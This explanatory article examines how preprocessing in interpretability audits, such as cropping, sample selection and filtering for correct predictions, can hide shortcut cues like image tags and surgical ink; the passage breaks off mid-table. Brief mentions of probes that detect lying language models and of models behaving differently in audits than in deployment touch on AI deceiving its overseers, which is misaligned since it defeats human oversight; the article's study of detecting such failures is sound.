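# How preprocessing in interpretability studies hides the shortcuts a model uses

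## How a preprocessing step can hide a cue from an explanation

Interpretability research tries to establish how a trained model arrives at its outputs. One of its main uses is auditing models to find out what they rely on. Audits are necessary because a model can score well for bad reasons, and ordinary testing often fails to expose them. Delzer and Bender (2026) explain in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that the usual cause is that test data tend to contain the same misleading patterns as the training data, so a model that exploits them passes.

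Almost every audit begins with preprocessing, which *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (2024) defines broadly as all the steps between the rawest available data and the input to the learning algorithm. Researchers crop images, trim recordings and pick clean examples. Most of these steps are sensible, but they can also remove the cue that drives the model's decisions in real use.

The standard example of a model that is right for a bad reason is a classifier that recognised horses by a source tag. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a deep neural network with an older kind of model, a Fisher vector classifier, on the PASCAL VOC 2007 image benchmark. Both recognised horses accurately. Heatmaps of the image regions that contributed most to each decision highlighted the horse and rider for the network,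 but the lower left corner for the Fisher classifier. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag in that corner. Removing the tag weakened the Fisher classifier's decision considerably and left the network's almost unchanged. Adding the tag to a picture of a Ferrari changed the Fisher classifier's prediction from "car" to "horse".

The tag is a cue, meaning any part or property of an input that can change a model's output. It is also a shortcut, meaning a cue that the model relies on and that predicts the right answer in the training data without being a sound reason for it. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, by Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), popularised the term and illustrates it with a story about laboratory rats. The rats seemed to tell apart the colours of maze walls, but lost the ability once the experimenters controlled for the smell of the paint. *Navigating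 Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes a correlation in the data from a model's use of it, and only a correlation that the model uses is a shortcut. This distinction matters for the horse pictures because the same tags were available to two models and only one depended on them. The problem is not confined to old classifiers. A team at BIFOLD, a Berlin machine learning institute, has found similar behaviour in several commonly used image foundation models, where common benchmarks did not detect it.

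An explanation, in the sense used here, is any output of a method meant to show what a model relies on. The heatmap is an attribution, an explanation that gives each part of the input a score for its contribution to the output. In the method Lapuschkin and colleagues used, layer-wise relevance propagation, the scores add up to the model's output. Other methods look inside the network:

- A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections said to carry out a particular task.
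- Learned features come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite activations (the numbers a model computes internally) as a few active features out of a large learned set.
- A probe is a small classifier trained on activations to detect some property of the input or of the model's state. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), for instance, trained probes to detect lies by language models in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*

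All of these methods start from whatever the network received, which may differ a good deal from the original file.

### From the raw file to the heatmap

Suppose a horse photograph, 500 pixels wide and 375 high, has a tag in the bottom left corner. An auditor has to select this photograph before computing an explanation for it. If a fifth of the horse pictures have the tag, a random sample of five will include no tagged pictures about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). An auditor who prefers tidy compositions may miss the tag more often than that.

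The picture then has to fit the network's input, typically a square of 224 by 224 pixels. *Classifier-agnostic saliency map extraction* (2018) describes two common ways to do this. Some researchers resize the whole picture to the square, which distorts it but keeps everything. Others shrink it until the shorter edge is 224 pixels and keep the central square, but the paper warns that more than half of the region containing the object can then fall outside the crop. Our photograph shrinks to about 299 by 224 pixels, and the crop discards about 37 columns on each side, a quarter of the width in all, so a tag that fits in the leftmost eighth of the picture is lost.

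The explanation method then runs on the cropped image, so it has no access to the discarded columns. *Greedy PIG* (2023), which introduces an attribution method, notes in passing that the network's input is a block of 224 × 224 × 3 numbers, so the attribution map has that shape too. The map therefore has no cell where a score for the missing tag could appear. Even a cue that survives the crop can be lost later, when a method groups pixels together or when researchers display only the highest scores. *Greedy PIG* draws some of its pictures by keeping the top-scoring values and replacing the rest with grey.

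A cue can be lost from text in a similar way. A deployed language model receives the user's words along with a system prompt, tool definitions and automatic reminders, and an audit may leave these out or supply different ones. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) notes that simulated audits are valid only if the model behaves in them as it would in deployment. For coding tasks, it proposes running the audited model inside a real agent program, such as Claude Code, so that the surrounding text matches what the model would see in deployment.

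### When a cue counts as hidden

Let f be the model and x a raw input. The deployed pipeline D is everything that happens to x before it reaches the model in real use. The audit pipeline A is everything that happens to it before it reaches the model in the audit. The cue effect is the change in the output when someone removes the cue from the raw input and keeps all else the same. It can be measured through either pipeline:

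Cue effect in use = f(D(x)) − f(D(x without the cue))

Cue effect in the audit = f(A(x)) − f(A(x without the cue))

The audit hides the cue when the cue has a large effect on the model's output in use but a near-zero effect in the audit. What counts as large depends on the application, but an effect big enough to move the output across a decision threshold surely qualifies.

A hypothetical skin-cancer classifier computes a score of 0.2 + 0.3 × lesion + 0.4 × ink mark and raises an alarm if the score is 0.5 or above. "Lesion" is 1 if the spot is malignant and 0 if it is benign. "Ink mark" is 1 if someone has drawn on the skin beside the spot and 0 otherwise. In use, the classifier receives the whole photograph, but the auditors crop tightly around the spot, which removes the ink.

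| Lesion | Ink mark | Score in use | Score after the audit's crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | No | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Benign | Yes | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Malignant | No | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Malignant | Yes | 0.9 | 0.5 |

A benign spot with ink beside it scores 0.6 in use, which is a false alarm, and 0.2 after the crop removes the ink. The cue effect is therefore 0.4 in use and zero in the audit. The model makes no mistakes on the cropped images. An attribution for a malignant spot would assign 0.3 to the lesion and nothing to ink, which is accurate for the cropped image because it contains no ink.

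A better explanation method would not reveal the cue, because cropping turns the marked and unmarked photographs into the same image. The audit therefore measures a cue effect of exactly zero for every possible model, even one that responds only to ink. Zhan, Yu and Jia (2026) describe this problem for scientific datasets in *Position: AI for Science Should Treat Measurement-to-Dataset Pipelines as Inference Components*. They observe that many preprocessing steps are many-to-one, meaning that different originals come out identical and no later step can recover the difference. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) make the related argument that a more faithful explanation, one that reports more correctly what a model relies on, improves only the description of the model. They are concerned with scientists who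 infer facts about nature from a model, but in the same way, a faithful explanation of how a model treats cropped images does not show how it treats the original photographs.

*Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of detectors for machine-written Russian text, contains a real case much like the toy one. The researchers removed the emphasis markers from one text. Its full profile, 14,485 characters long, stayed byte-for-byte identical. But the detectors' preprocessing also counted formatting and separated headings from prose, and lines it had treated as bold headings now counted as prose. The probability of machine authorship fell from 0.97–1.00 to 0.03–0.23 in all six models to which the test applied. A blind comparison of the two versions used only the full profile and found that the change had no effect, which was correct for that profile.

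The cue effect describes one input, but an auditor may also want to know how much error a shortcut causes across all the inputs a system meets. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) splits a model's expected squared error into two parts: the error of the same model after averaging its output over the misleading feature, and the variation in output that the feature causes. The split holds if the feature carries no extra information about the right answer in deployment. Suppose a share q of the skin photographs carry ink, regardless of diagnosis. The variation term is then 0.4² × q(1 − q), or 0.04 when half the photographs are marked. It falls to zero when all of them are marked, even though every benign spot then triggers the alarm and the effect on each photograph is still 0.4. An audit should therefore measure the effect on individual inputs as well.

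### Deletion, selection and missing credit

Cropping deletes the ink from the raw input, but a cue can also be hidden by choosing examples that never contained it. *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks* (Linhardt, Müller and Montavon, 2023) describes a user who receives a horse classifier from a third party, along with a few images that carry no copyright tags. The explanations highlight the horses, so the user approves the model, which then labels tagged cats as horses. No step of this pipeline would have removed a tag. For an untagged picture, x and "x without the cue" are the same file, so the cue effect is zero whatever the preprocessing. Removing the crop would fix the skin audit, but the horse audit needs pictures with tags in them.

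A cue can also reach the model and change its output without the explanation method identifying it. Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) tested for this in *Right for the Wrong Reason*. They added an artificial cue (a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanting obstruction) to between 0 and 100 per cent of the positive images in a set of chest X-rays, then trained classifiers to detect an enlarged heart. They scored the explanations only on images where adding or removing the cue flipped the prediction, which showed that the model relied on it. SHAP, which in their set-up scored groups of neighbouring pixels, located the tag extremely well but struggled with the bright lines. The researchers think this is because a small tag is more likely to fall wholly inside the pixel groups. Guided Backpropagation, a gradient-based method, gave the cue region similar scores whether or not the classifier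 relied on it. The formal test above would not detect this failure, because the cue effect is just as large in the audit as in use. Detecting it requires comparing the explanation with a separate measurement of the cue's effect.

### Changing the system or concealing the cue

Cropping doesn't make an audit misleading if the developers of the skin classifier crop every photograph in training, in the audit and in the clinic. The crop is then part of the system, so a benign spot with ink beside it scores 0.2 for the patient too, and an audit that finds no dependence on ink is right. If only the auditors crop, the patient still gets the false alarm and the audit hides its cause. The cropping code can be identical in both cases, so an auditor has to know where each step runs. *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* distinguishes steps that run only in training from steps that must also run at prediction,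 and the audit is a third place to check. Auditors can keep the audit consistent with the deployed system by treating preprocessing and model as a single function. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) does this for tables of data, fixing the preprocessing after training and reporting scores for the original columns.

*Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (2026) describes a change to the system, despite the word "auditing" in its title. The researchers suppressed words that gave away a patient's discharge, and the resulting models relied less on those words. In several settings, accuracy measures fell modestly, while overconfidence decreased and calibration improved. The researchers consider the lost accuracy acceptable because some of it had come from information that would not be valid at prediction time.

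Even a preprocessing step that is applied consistently can create a cue. The deep network that Lapuschkin and colleagues tested accepted only square images, so the researchers padded the borders of the others. On aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network learned to use it. An automated method that groups similar heatmaps revealed this, but inspecting heatmaps by hand across all 20 classes did not. An audit that trimmed the borders for neatness would have hidden the shortcut.

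Auditing under the wrong conditions can also lead engineers to choose the wrong repair. In *Same World, Different Knowledge*, Min, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated quadrotor drone in which a wind estimator and a flight predictor share calibration values. When only the wind estimator received a positive 10 per cent calibration error, an estimator trained to tolerate such errors performed better. When the error was in the shared values, as it would be in the connected system, the estimator without that training performed better, apparently because its bias partly offset the predictor's own error. This reversal is reported for errors in one direction.

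### Crossed designs

The drop from 0.6 in use to 0.2 after the crop does not prove that ink is responsible, because the crop also changes the magnification and removes the surrounding skin, and either might change the score. A crossed design, which varies two factors independently and measures every combination, addresses this. Here the factors are the cue (present or absent) and the pipeline (deployed or audit), which give the four scores in the formal statement. Subtracting the cue's effect in the audit pipeline from its effect in the deployed pipeline gives the part that the audit pipeline removed, here 0.4 − 0 = 0.4.

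Researchers can cross training with testing in the same way to find out whether a model learned to use a cue or whether the cue would disturb any model. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) uses part of this design. It compares an emotion classifier trained on ordinary speech recordings with one trained on a version corrupted with coughs, explaining both models' decisions on a recording with a cough left in. The cough was the most important region for the model trained on corrupted data. The other model's explanation centred on the word "great", with a little weight on the cough. Without the model trained on ordinary recordings, researchers couldn't tell how much of the cough's importance came from the corrupted training data.

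When retraining is impractical, researchers can use existing data instead. *UNMASK* (2026) sorts a text classifier's training examples by whether a cue is present and whether the correct label matches the one the cue suggests. If the cue is present but the correct label contradicts it, and the model predicts the suggested label more often than it does on examples without the cue, the model may be relying on the cue. This comparison doesn't prove it, because texts that contain the cue may differ in other ways. *UNMASK* uses it to screen cues before generating edited texts to test them properly.

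Each extra on/off preprocessing choice doubles the number of combinations to test in a full crossing. In *Same Brain, Different Prediction*, Hou, Wu and colleagues (2026) crossed seven preprocessing choices for brain recordings, which makes 128 pipelines, and ran the same trained models through all of them. On one four-class task, 42.4 per cent of predictions differed from those under the reference pipeline, compared with 2.6 per cent on the most stable task. The model on the four-class task was right only 37.6 per cent of the time, so many of those changes may reflect a weak classifier and not a shortcut. Hou and colleagues also found that tuning the steps one at a time came within 2.5 percentage points of the best pipeline's accuracy on every dataset.

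Changing one thing at a time is not enough to identify a hidden cue. Suppose an auditor starts with the cropped photograph of the benign, marked spot. Removing the ink does not change the score. Undoing the crop instead raises it by 0.4, so the auditor blames the magnification or the surrounding skin. To identify the ink as the cause, the auditor must also test the uncropped photograph without ink, which scores 0.2.

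## Choosing which examples to explain

An audit can use the deployed pipeline unchanged and still miss a shortcut, as the untagged horse pictures showed. If none of the chosen examples contains the cue, attribution cannot score it. At most, attribution can give a strange score to whatever appears in the cue's place.

The formulas behind common methods show why. Linhardt and colleagues point out that layer-wise relevance propagation, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input all build their scores from terms of the same form. The share of credit that a neuron gets through its connection to a neuron in the next layer is

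R = a × ρ(w) × d

Here a is the neuron's activation and w is the weight of the connection. The function ρ increases with w and is zero when w is zero (often ρ(w) = w), and d reflects how the rest of the network uses the next neuron. A neuron that responds only to copyright tags has a = 0 on every picture without a tag, so its score on those pictures is zero whatever the value of w.

Methods that treat the model as a black box have the same problem. Suppose two classifiers agree on all untagged pictures, and on any altered copies that the method makes of them, but disagree on tagged ones. Both give the method the same outputs, so it produces the same heatmaps for the untagged pictures. Real models rarely match this closely. A model that relied on tags in training may have learned less about horses, so its heatmaps for untagged horses may look slightly odd. The evidence is mixed on whether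 an auditor can make use of this oddness.

### Models that pass on clean data

Linhardt and colleagues designed experiments in which the user has only clean data. The model's training data contained an artefact in one class. The user received 700 clean images per class, all of which the model classified correctly. Where there were too few such images, the researchers repeated some. The test images came in two versions, one clean and one with the artefact added to every image in every class, so any gap in accuracy between the two comes from the artefact.

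In the simplest experiment, the researchers put a three-pixel mark in the corner of 70 per cent of the eights in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The trained model was about 30 per cent less accurate when every test digit carried the mark than when none did. A user with only unmarked digits could not have predicted this drop.

The skin-lesion experiment used an artefact already in the data. In the ISIC 2019 collection, about 1.5 per cent of the training photographs of ordinary moles contain coloured patches. The researchers trained a classifier on the collection, removed the patched images by hand to make the user's clean set, and pasted a patch onto the test images. They then tried the obvious remedy of retraining the model on the clean images. Its accuracy on clean images improved, but its accuracy on patched images barely changed.

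This makes sense because ordinary training changes a connection only when the neuron feeding it is active, so clean images don't change the outgoing connections of an inactive "patch neuron". But the learning rate for retraining, which sets the size of each adjustment, was also only a thousandth of the rate the researchers had first used to train the skin classifier. On the digits, where the rate was much higher, retraining did remove most of the damage, although it needed more than 200 images per class to reach 90 per cent accuracy on marked digits, while the other remedies needed only 25. So retraining on clean data can weaken a shortcut, but a rise in accuracy on clean images doesn't show that it has.

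For the ImageNet experiments, the researchers used two popular networks from a public software library, so they did not have to train a flawed model. They tested these networks on artefacts that occur in ImageNet itself. A watermark and web address appear on 43.8 per cent of the training pictures of cartons, and a grey frame surrounds 2.8 per cent of those of mountain bikes. Adding the artefacts to the test pictures reduced the accuracy of these networks too.

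### Pruning what clean data never activates

Linhardt and colleagues' own remedy weakens the parts of the network that the clean data do not use. It tries to preserve the explanations that the user has approved while making the model less responsive to everything else. For a single connection, write r₀ for ρ(w) before the change and r for ρ(w) after it. The method picks the r that minimises

E[(a r d − a r₀ d)²] + λ E[(r d)²]

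where E is the average over the clean data. The first term penalises changes to the approved explanations. The second penalises a strong connection whether or not the neuron is active, and λ sets how heavily. Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives

r E[a²d²] − r₀ E[a²d²] + λ r E[d²] = 0

and therefore

r = r₀ × E[a²d²] / (E[a²d²] + λ E[d²])

If a and d are independent, E[a²d²] equals E[a²] × E[d²], and E[d²] cancels. What remains is r = c × r₀, with

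c = E[a²] / (E[a²] + λ)

For the attribution methods above, the rule multiplies the weight by c, which is equivalent to multiplying the neuron's activation by c. A neuron that clean data never activate has E[a²] = 0, so c = 0 and the rule disconnects it. A neuron with E[a²] = λ loses half its influence, and one with E[a²] = 99λ loses 1 per cent.

The rule cannot tell a shortcut from a sound feature that is rare. If the clean set contains no grey horses, the rule treats a neuron that detects grey horses the same way as one that detects tags. The rule also has trouble when one neuron detects both a shortcut and a sound feature, so the researchers' preferred version applies the factor to common patterns of activation across many neurons (the principal components) instead of to single neurons.

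On the skin images, this version was the only method that raised accuracy on patched images by more than 10 percentage points, and it kept its accuracy on clean ones. No method removed the dependence entirely. This version was also the most robust on the carton tasks, except that retraining did better at telling cartons from envelopes. The clearest result came from text, where the researchers added the sentence "But that's just my unrefined opinion" to a quarter of the positive film reviews in a training set. The resulting classifier was 92.4 per cent accurate on ordinary reviews, but 50 per cent accurate, no better than guessing, when every review ended with that sentence. After pruning, it was 90.1 per cent accurate on ordinary reviews and 88.8 per cent accurate on those ending with the sentence.

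The loss of 2.3 points of accuracy on ordinary reviews is typical. On the digits, accuracy fell by about 4 per cent, though lighter pruning would have removed the shortcut without any loss. The user can't find that lighter setting without marked digits to test on, so Linhardt and colleagues choose the strongest pruning that lowers validation accuracy by at most 5 per cent, a rule they call a heuristic. In the task of telling mountain bikes from tandems, neither pruning nor any other remedy improved on the original model when every picture had a grey frame. The researchers suspect that the frame had little effect to begin with, so the loss of useful features outweighed the gain.

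Pruning can help an auditor choose which examples to explain, although it doesn't identify the shortcut. In one experiment, researchers pruned a classifier that detected blond hair in portraits and looked at new pictures on which the original and pruned versions disagreed strongly. Heatmaps for these pictures showed that the original model had counted shirt collars as evidence against blond hair. When the researchers covered the bottom of the pictures, the original model detected more of the blond people in groups such as men and people wearing neckties, which supported this finding.

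### Whether clean examples contain a hint

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, directly tested whether explanations of clean inputs reveal a shortcut. They trained models on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs, with a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background added to one class. To check whether a model had learned the cue, they added it to clean images that the model had assigned to other classes and counted how many the model then assigned to the cue's class. They called a model "spurious" if it reassigned more than 85 per cent of the images, and "normal" if it reassigned fewer than 10 per cent for every cue and class.

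They then compared heatmaps using a standard index of visual similarity, where 1 means identical. The table shows the range across four attribution methods for the hand X-rays.

| Situation | Heatmaps compared | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known cue | Shortcut model on marked images, against an ideal map of the cue | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Unknown cue | Shortcut model against normal model, both on clean images | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
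| False alarm | Shortcut model against normal model, both on marked images | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

A high score is good in the first row and bad in the other two. The methods located a tag when the images contained one, but failed on blur even when the images contained it. Guided Backpropagation had the highest tag score in every row, so it was the best at locating a known tag and the worst at distinguishing the two models.

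The unknown-cue scores are harder to interpret than Adebayo and colleagues suggest. Three of the four methods score between 0.2 and 0.4, which by their own rule of thumb means weak similarity. The two models' clean-image heatmaps therefore evidently did differ, although Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods do not reveal an unknown tag. However, an auditor usually has only one model, with no normal counterpart to compare it with. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, also object to the index itself. In a toy test, heatmaps made of pure noise scored 0.97 on the known-cue measure and almost 1 on the other two.

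Adebayo and colleagues' user study is more informative. They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some participants knew which cues to watch for. The explanations were SmoothGrad heatmaps, scores from TCAV (which measures a model's sensitivity to concepts the user supplies), or the training images that most influenced a prediction. The table gives median ratings.

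| Explanation | Normal model, not warned | Shortcut model, not warned | Normal model, warned | Shortcut model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who were warned and saw TCAV scores rejected the shortcut model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods works when the user does not know the cue. That seems slightly harsh, because unwarned participants who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the shortcut model a point below the normal one, unlike those who saw no explanations. Still, their median rating of 3 is lukewarm and unlikely to stop a deployment.

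TCAV and influential images also depend on what the auditor selects. TCAV can reveal reliance on a hospital tag only if someone thinks to supply tagged images as a concept. When the researchers supplied only medical concepts, such as the joints of the hand, a statistical test could not distinguish the shortcut model's scores from the normal model's. With influential images, the auditor must start from a tagged test image and notice that the most influential training images are tagged too.

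The best evidence that explanations of clean examples contain a hint of the shortcut comes from Cardozo and colleagues. For each of three artificial cues, they trained 200 models on pictures of simple shapes, 100 that relied on the cue and 100 that did not. They then trained a classifier to tell from a single explanation which kind of model had produced it, and tested it on explanations from new models. Given heatmaps of cue-free pictures, the classifier was right 84 to 90 per cent of the time for the class that the cue had marked in training, and 59 to 69 per cent of the time for other classes. Guessing would be right half the time.

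This could happen, for example, if a model treats a missing stripe as evidence, so that its heatmap highlights the empty place where the stripe would have been. Cardozo and colleagues built this behaviour into the idealised heatmaps in their toy test. But people often cannot see the information the classifier used, and the classifier learned from 140 models with known answers. To copy the method, an auditor would have to train a similar collection of models, which requires guessing the cue.

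### Studies in which explanations found the cue

Several studies report that explanations revealed planted shortcuts. In the chest X-ray study by Sun and colleagues, the test images contained the cue as often as the training images did. The researchers measured what fraction of the cue's pixels ranked among the top 10 per cent in the heatmap, and checked whether the heatmap changed when they added or removed the cue. SHAP and Attri-Net, a classifier designed to produce its own heatmaps, did best, but only Attri-Net made the bright vertical lines easy to see. Sun and colleagues conclude that both methods can reliably identify reliance on a false cue.

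Sun and colleagues' findings conflict less with those of Adebayo and colleagues than the two conclusions suggest. Sun and colleagues scored only images whose prediction flips with the cue. This is a good way to evaluate an explanation method, but an auditor can't select those images without already knowing the cue. Sun and colleagues' result shows that some methods find a cue in images that contain it, which Adebayo and colleagues also found for visible tags.

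Studies of audio models support the same conclusion. In the emotion-recognition experiment in *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, the explanations located the added coughs with an average AUC of 0.92, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) describes a test with five planted correlations, four of which the models learned as shortcuts. The researchers' method described three of those four precisely, but for the fourth, where the cue was wind, it reported a continuous sound. It reported no shortcuts for models that had none. These results are encouraging, but the method looks for recurring sounds, so it needs examples in which the sound recurs.

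Adebayo and colleagues advise computing attributions for inputs that contain the suspected cue, and for the output class that the cue favours. In their hand X-rays, the tag marked prepubertal children, so the auditor should explain the score for that class. This works when the auditor already suspects a cue, but otherwise they have to rely on enough examples containing it turning up by chance.

### How many examples are enough

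If a cue appears in a share p of cases, the probability that n random examples all lack it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to the artefacts in Linhardt and colleagues' image experiments, where p is the share of the affected class's training images that contain the artefact.

| Artefact | Share p | Missed by 10 examples | Missed by 50 | Missed by 200 | Examples for a 95% chance of seeing one |
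|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark on eights | 0.70 | under 0.01% | about 0 | about 0 | 3 |
| Watermark on cartons | 0.438 | 0.3% | about 0 | about 0 | 6 |
| Frame on mountain bikes | 0.028 | 75% | 24% | 0.3% | 106 |
| Patch beside moles | 0.015 | 86% | 47% | 5% | 199 |

An auditor needs roughly 3/p examples for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a rare cue at least once, where p is the fraction of examples that contain it. That estimate is optimistic, because the 1.5 per cent figure applies to photographs of ordinary moles, and an auditor who samples from all eight diagnoses will see patches less often. If moles made up half the sample and no other class had patches, 50 examples would miss them 69 per cent of the time. Seeing one patch may also not be enough, because a single odd heatmap is easy to dismiss. A random sample of 200 mole photographs has a 42 per cent chance of containing fewer than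 three patches.

Software can compute far more heatmaps than a person can inspect. Delzer and Bender tried to use spectral relevance analysis, the clustering method that exposed the aeroplane padding, to label which images contained a misleading cue. They could not get usable labels for four of their nine dataset versions. Some of the successes took extensive tuning, and Delzer and Bender doubt that someone who did not already know the cue could have reproduced them. Their conditions were severe, since most datasets had 1,000 images and the rarest group made up as little as 1 per cent of a dataset.

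### Filters that remove the telling cases

The sampling formula assumes that cases with the cue can be sampled. If a filter removes them, p is zero and the probability of missing the cue is 1 for any n.

One such filter keeps only cases that the model predicts correctly. If the model follows a cue, this filter removes the cases that *UNMASK* uses for screening, in which the cue contradicts the correct label, because the model gets them wrong. In the hypothetical skin classifier, the filter discards every benign spot with ink beside it, because each one is a false alarm. Marked malignant spots survive, and an attribution for one of them would still give 0.4 to the ink. If the audit set contains marks only on benign spots, the filter removes every image with ink. Linhardt and colleagues used only correctly predicted images for their repairs, and it does seem reasonable to ask how a model succeeds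 before asking how it fails.

In one of Delzer and Bender's tasks, the model had to judge the brightness of a small square, but the brightness of the background matched the right answer in 98 per cent of images. In four of the 200 validation images, the background pointed to the wrong class. The model was right on 97.5 per cent of the validation images, but its average accuracy across the four combinations of class and background was only 49.7 per cent. These figures imply that it got five images wrong, including all four with a misleading background. Keeping only correct predictions would therefore remove all four of those images and just one of the other 196. On a balanced test set, the same model was right 51.1 per cent of the time.

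A stricter filter also requires the explanation to look right. For the blond-hair experiment, Linhardt and colleagues deliberately simulated a user who would see nothing wrong. This user accepts a picture only if at least 75 per cent of the attribution falls in the area where hair should be. An auditor who picks the clearest heatmaps for a report unintentionally applies much the same filter.

Researchers also drop messy images. Gareau, Browning and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning-level melanoma detection by interpretable machine learning and imaging biomarker cues*, cut a set of 668 skin photographs to 349 before comparing two melanoma classifiers. They excluded pictures with hair or surgical ink, lesions that extended beyond the frame, and some extreme cases such as ulcerated lesions. One classifier, Eclass, combined conventional algorithms that used 38 measurements of features such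 as colour and border sharpness. The other was a deep network that took the pixels as input. Eclass did slightly better, with an average AUC of 0.71 against the network's 0.67.

The study does not support the claim that a filter hid an ink shortcut. Gareau and colleagues write that both classifiers trained on the same 668 images, but their breakdown of 113 melanomas and 236 benign moles adds up to 349. Elsewhere they give 349 as the number of training images for Eclass and as the size of the current data set. Most likely, both classifiers were trained and tested on the filtered images, and "668" is a slip. In that case the network can't have learned an ink shortcut from these photographs, because the filter had removed the ink from the training data as well.

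The filter still limits what a clinic can learn from the comparison. Eclass failed on the 319 discarded images because at least one of its measurements could not be computed, whereas the network still worked on them. Gareau and colleagues report no accuracy for those images, so the network's response to ink and hair is unknown. The problem is worse if the network did train on all 668 photographs. It could then have learned to use the ink, and the test would not reveal this because none of the 349 test candidates would contain any.

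## Cropping and masking medical images

Gareau and colleagues dealt with ink and hair by discarding whole photographs. Medical imaging researchers often keep every image and crop out or mask the parts that shouldn't matter, leaving only the lungs in a chest X-ray or the lesion in a skin photograph. This hides a shortcut if the auditors crop or mask the images but the deployed system does not. Most of the studies below altered the images in both training and testing, or did so openly as an experiment. These studies show what cropping and masking can remove, but they don't document an audit that went wrong as a result.

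### What each operation does to an image

To make a bounding-box crop, a person or a program locates the region of interest, draws the smallest upright rectangle around it, sometimes adds a margin, discards everything outside, and resizes the rest to the network's input size.

A segmentation mask follows the region's exact outline. Let x be the image, m a grid of the same size with 1 for every pixel in the region and 0 for every other pixel, and b a fill colour, usually black. Multiplying pixel by pixel gives

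masked image = m × x + (1 − m) × b

An inverse mask blanks the region and keeps only what the mask would have excluded:

inverse-masked image = (1 − m) × x + m × b

An inverse lung mask on a chest X-ray leaves the shoulders, the neck, the heart and any lettering in the corners visible. A model that can still detect pneumonia in this image is using information from outside the lungs.

| Operation | Removes | Keeps | Creates |
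|---|---|---|---|
| Bounding-box crop | Everything outside the rectangle, and the region's original size and position | Everything inside the rectangle, including tubes, wires and neighbouring organs | A new magnification, and sometimes stretched proportions |
| Mask | Everything outside the region | The region's pixels, size and position | A sharp edge in the shape of the region |
| Inverse mask | The region's pixels | The surroundings, and the region's size and shape as a silhouette | The same sharp edge |

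The edge of a mask can reveal the diagnosis. The inner border of a lung mask runs along the heart, so an image still shows roughly how wide the heart is, whether it keeps only the lungs or blanks them out. A model could recognise an enlarged heart from either image. For this reason, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024), in *Mask of truth*, tested every mask in two versions, one with the exact outline and one with a rectangle that conceals the shape. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, worry instead that a model may learn to exploit the abrupt jump in brightness at the edge.

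The program that draws the mask can add its own cue. If it makes more mistakes on diseased lungs, a ragged mask becomes a sign of disease. Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection*, took precautions against this. Their software expected two separate lungs, deleted surplus pieces where the segmentation was least certain, and passed the worst cases to a person. They then cropped to a rectangle around the lungs, partly because small errors in the outline have less effect on a rectangular crop.

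Filling the blank area with something other than black avoids the hard edge. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) randomly reshuffled the pixels outside the mask each time the network saw an image. This destroys shapes and lettering without adding a consistent artefact. But the shuffled pixels keep their grey values, so a cue in the overall mix of light and dark remains intact.

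### Coloured patches and surgical ink

The skin photographs in the ISIC archive contain the coloured patches that Linhardt and colleagues used in their clean-data experiments. Petrie, Larson and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying acceptable artefact ranges for dermatologic classification algorithms*, report that several thousand of the archive's mole pictures have a large coloured disk near the mole. In early experiments, their networks learned to use the disks, so the researchers cropped the archive by hand, leaving a margin no wider than the lesion and cutting out disks, rulers and ink where they could. They also cropped the pictures because many lesions were so small in the frame that shrinking the picture would have lost their detail, and because one of the two networks accepted only square images.

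Petrie and colleagues trained and tested on the cropped pictures, so the crop changed the system they were studying. They did not deploy a classifier, so there was no second pipeline that might have handled pictures differently. They also do not report how the early networks performed with the disks left in, so the shortcut's effect on performance is unknown. Their AUCs of 0.91 and 0.92 for telling melanoma from other lesions apply to a classifier given tightly cropped pictures. A phone app using the same networks would need to crop its users' photographs the same way before anyone could expect similar results.

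*Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) measured what cropping can conceal. It tested a neural network that was approved in Europe as a medical device and had been trained on more than 120,000 skin images. The researchers photographed 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas with and without violet surgical ink on the skin, then cropped the ink out by hand. In the table, specificity is the share of benign moles that the classifier correctly cleared, and the counts are calculated from the reported percentages.

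| Pictures | Specificity (95% interval) | False alarms among 107 moles | Melanomas found out of 23 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 84.1% (76.0–89.8) | 17 | 22 | 0.969 |
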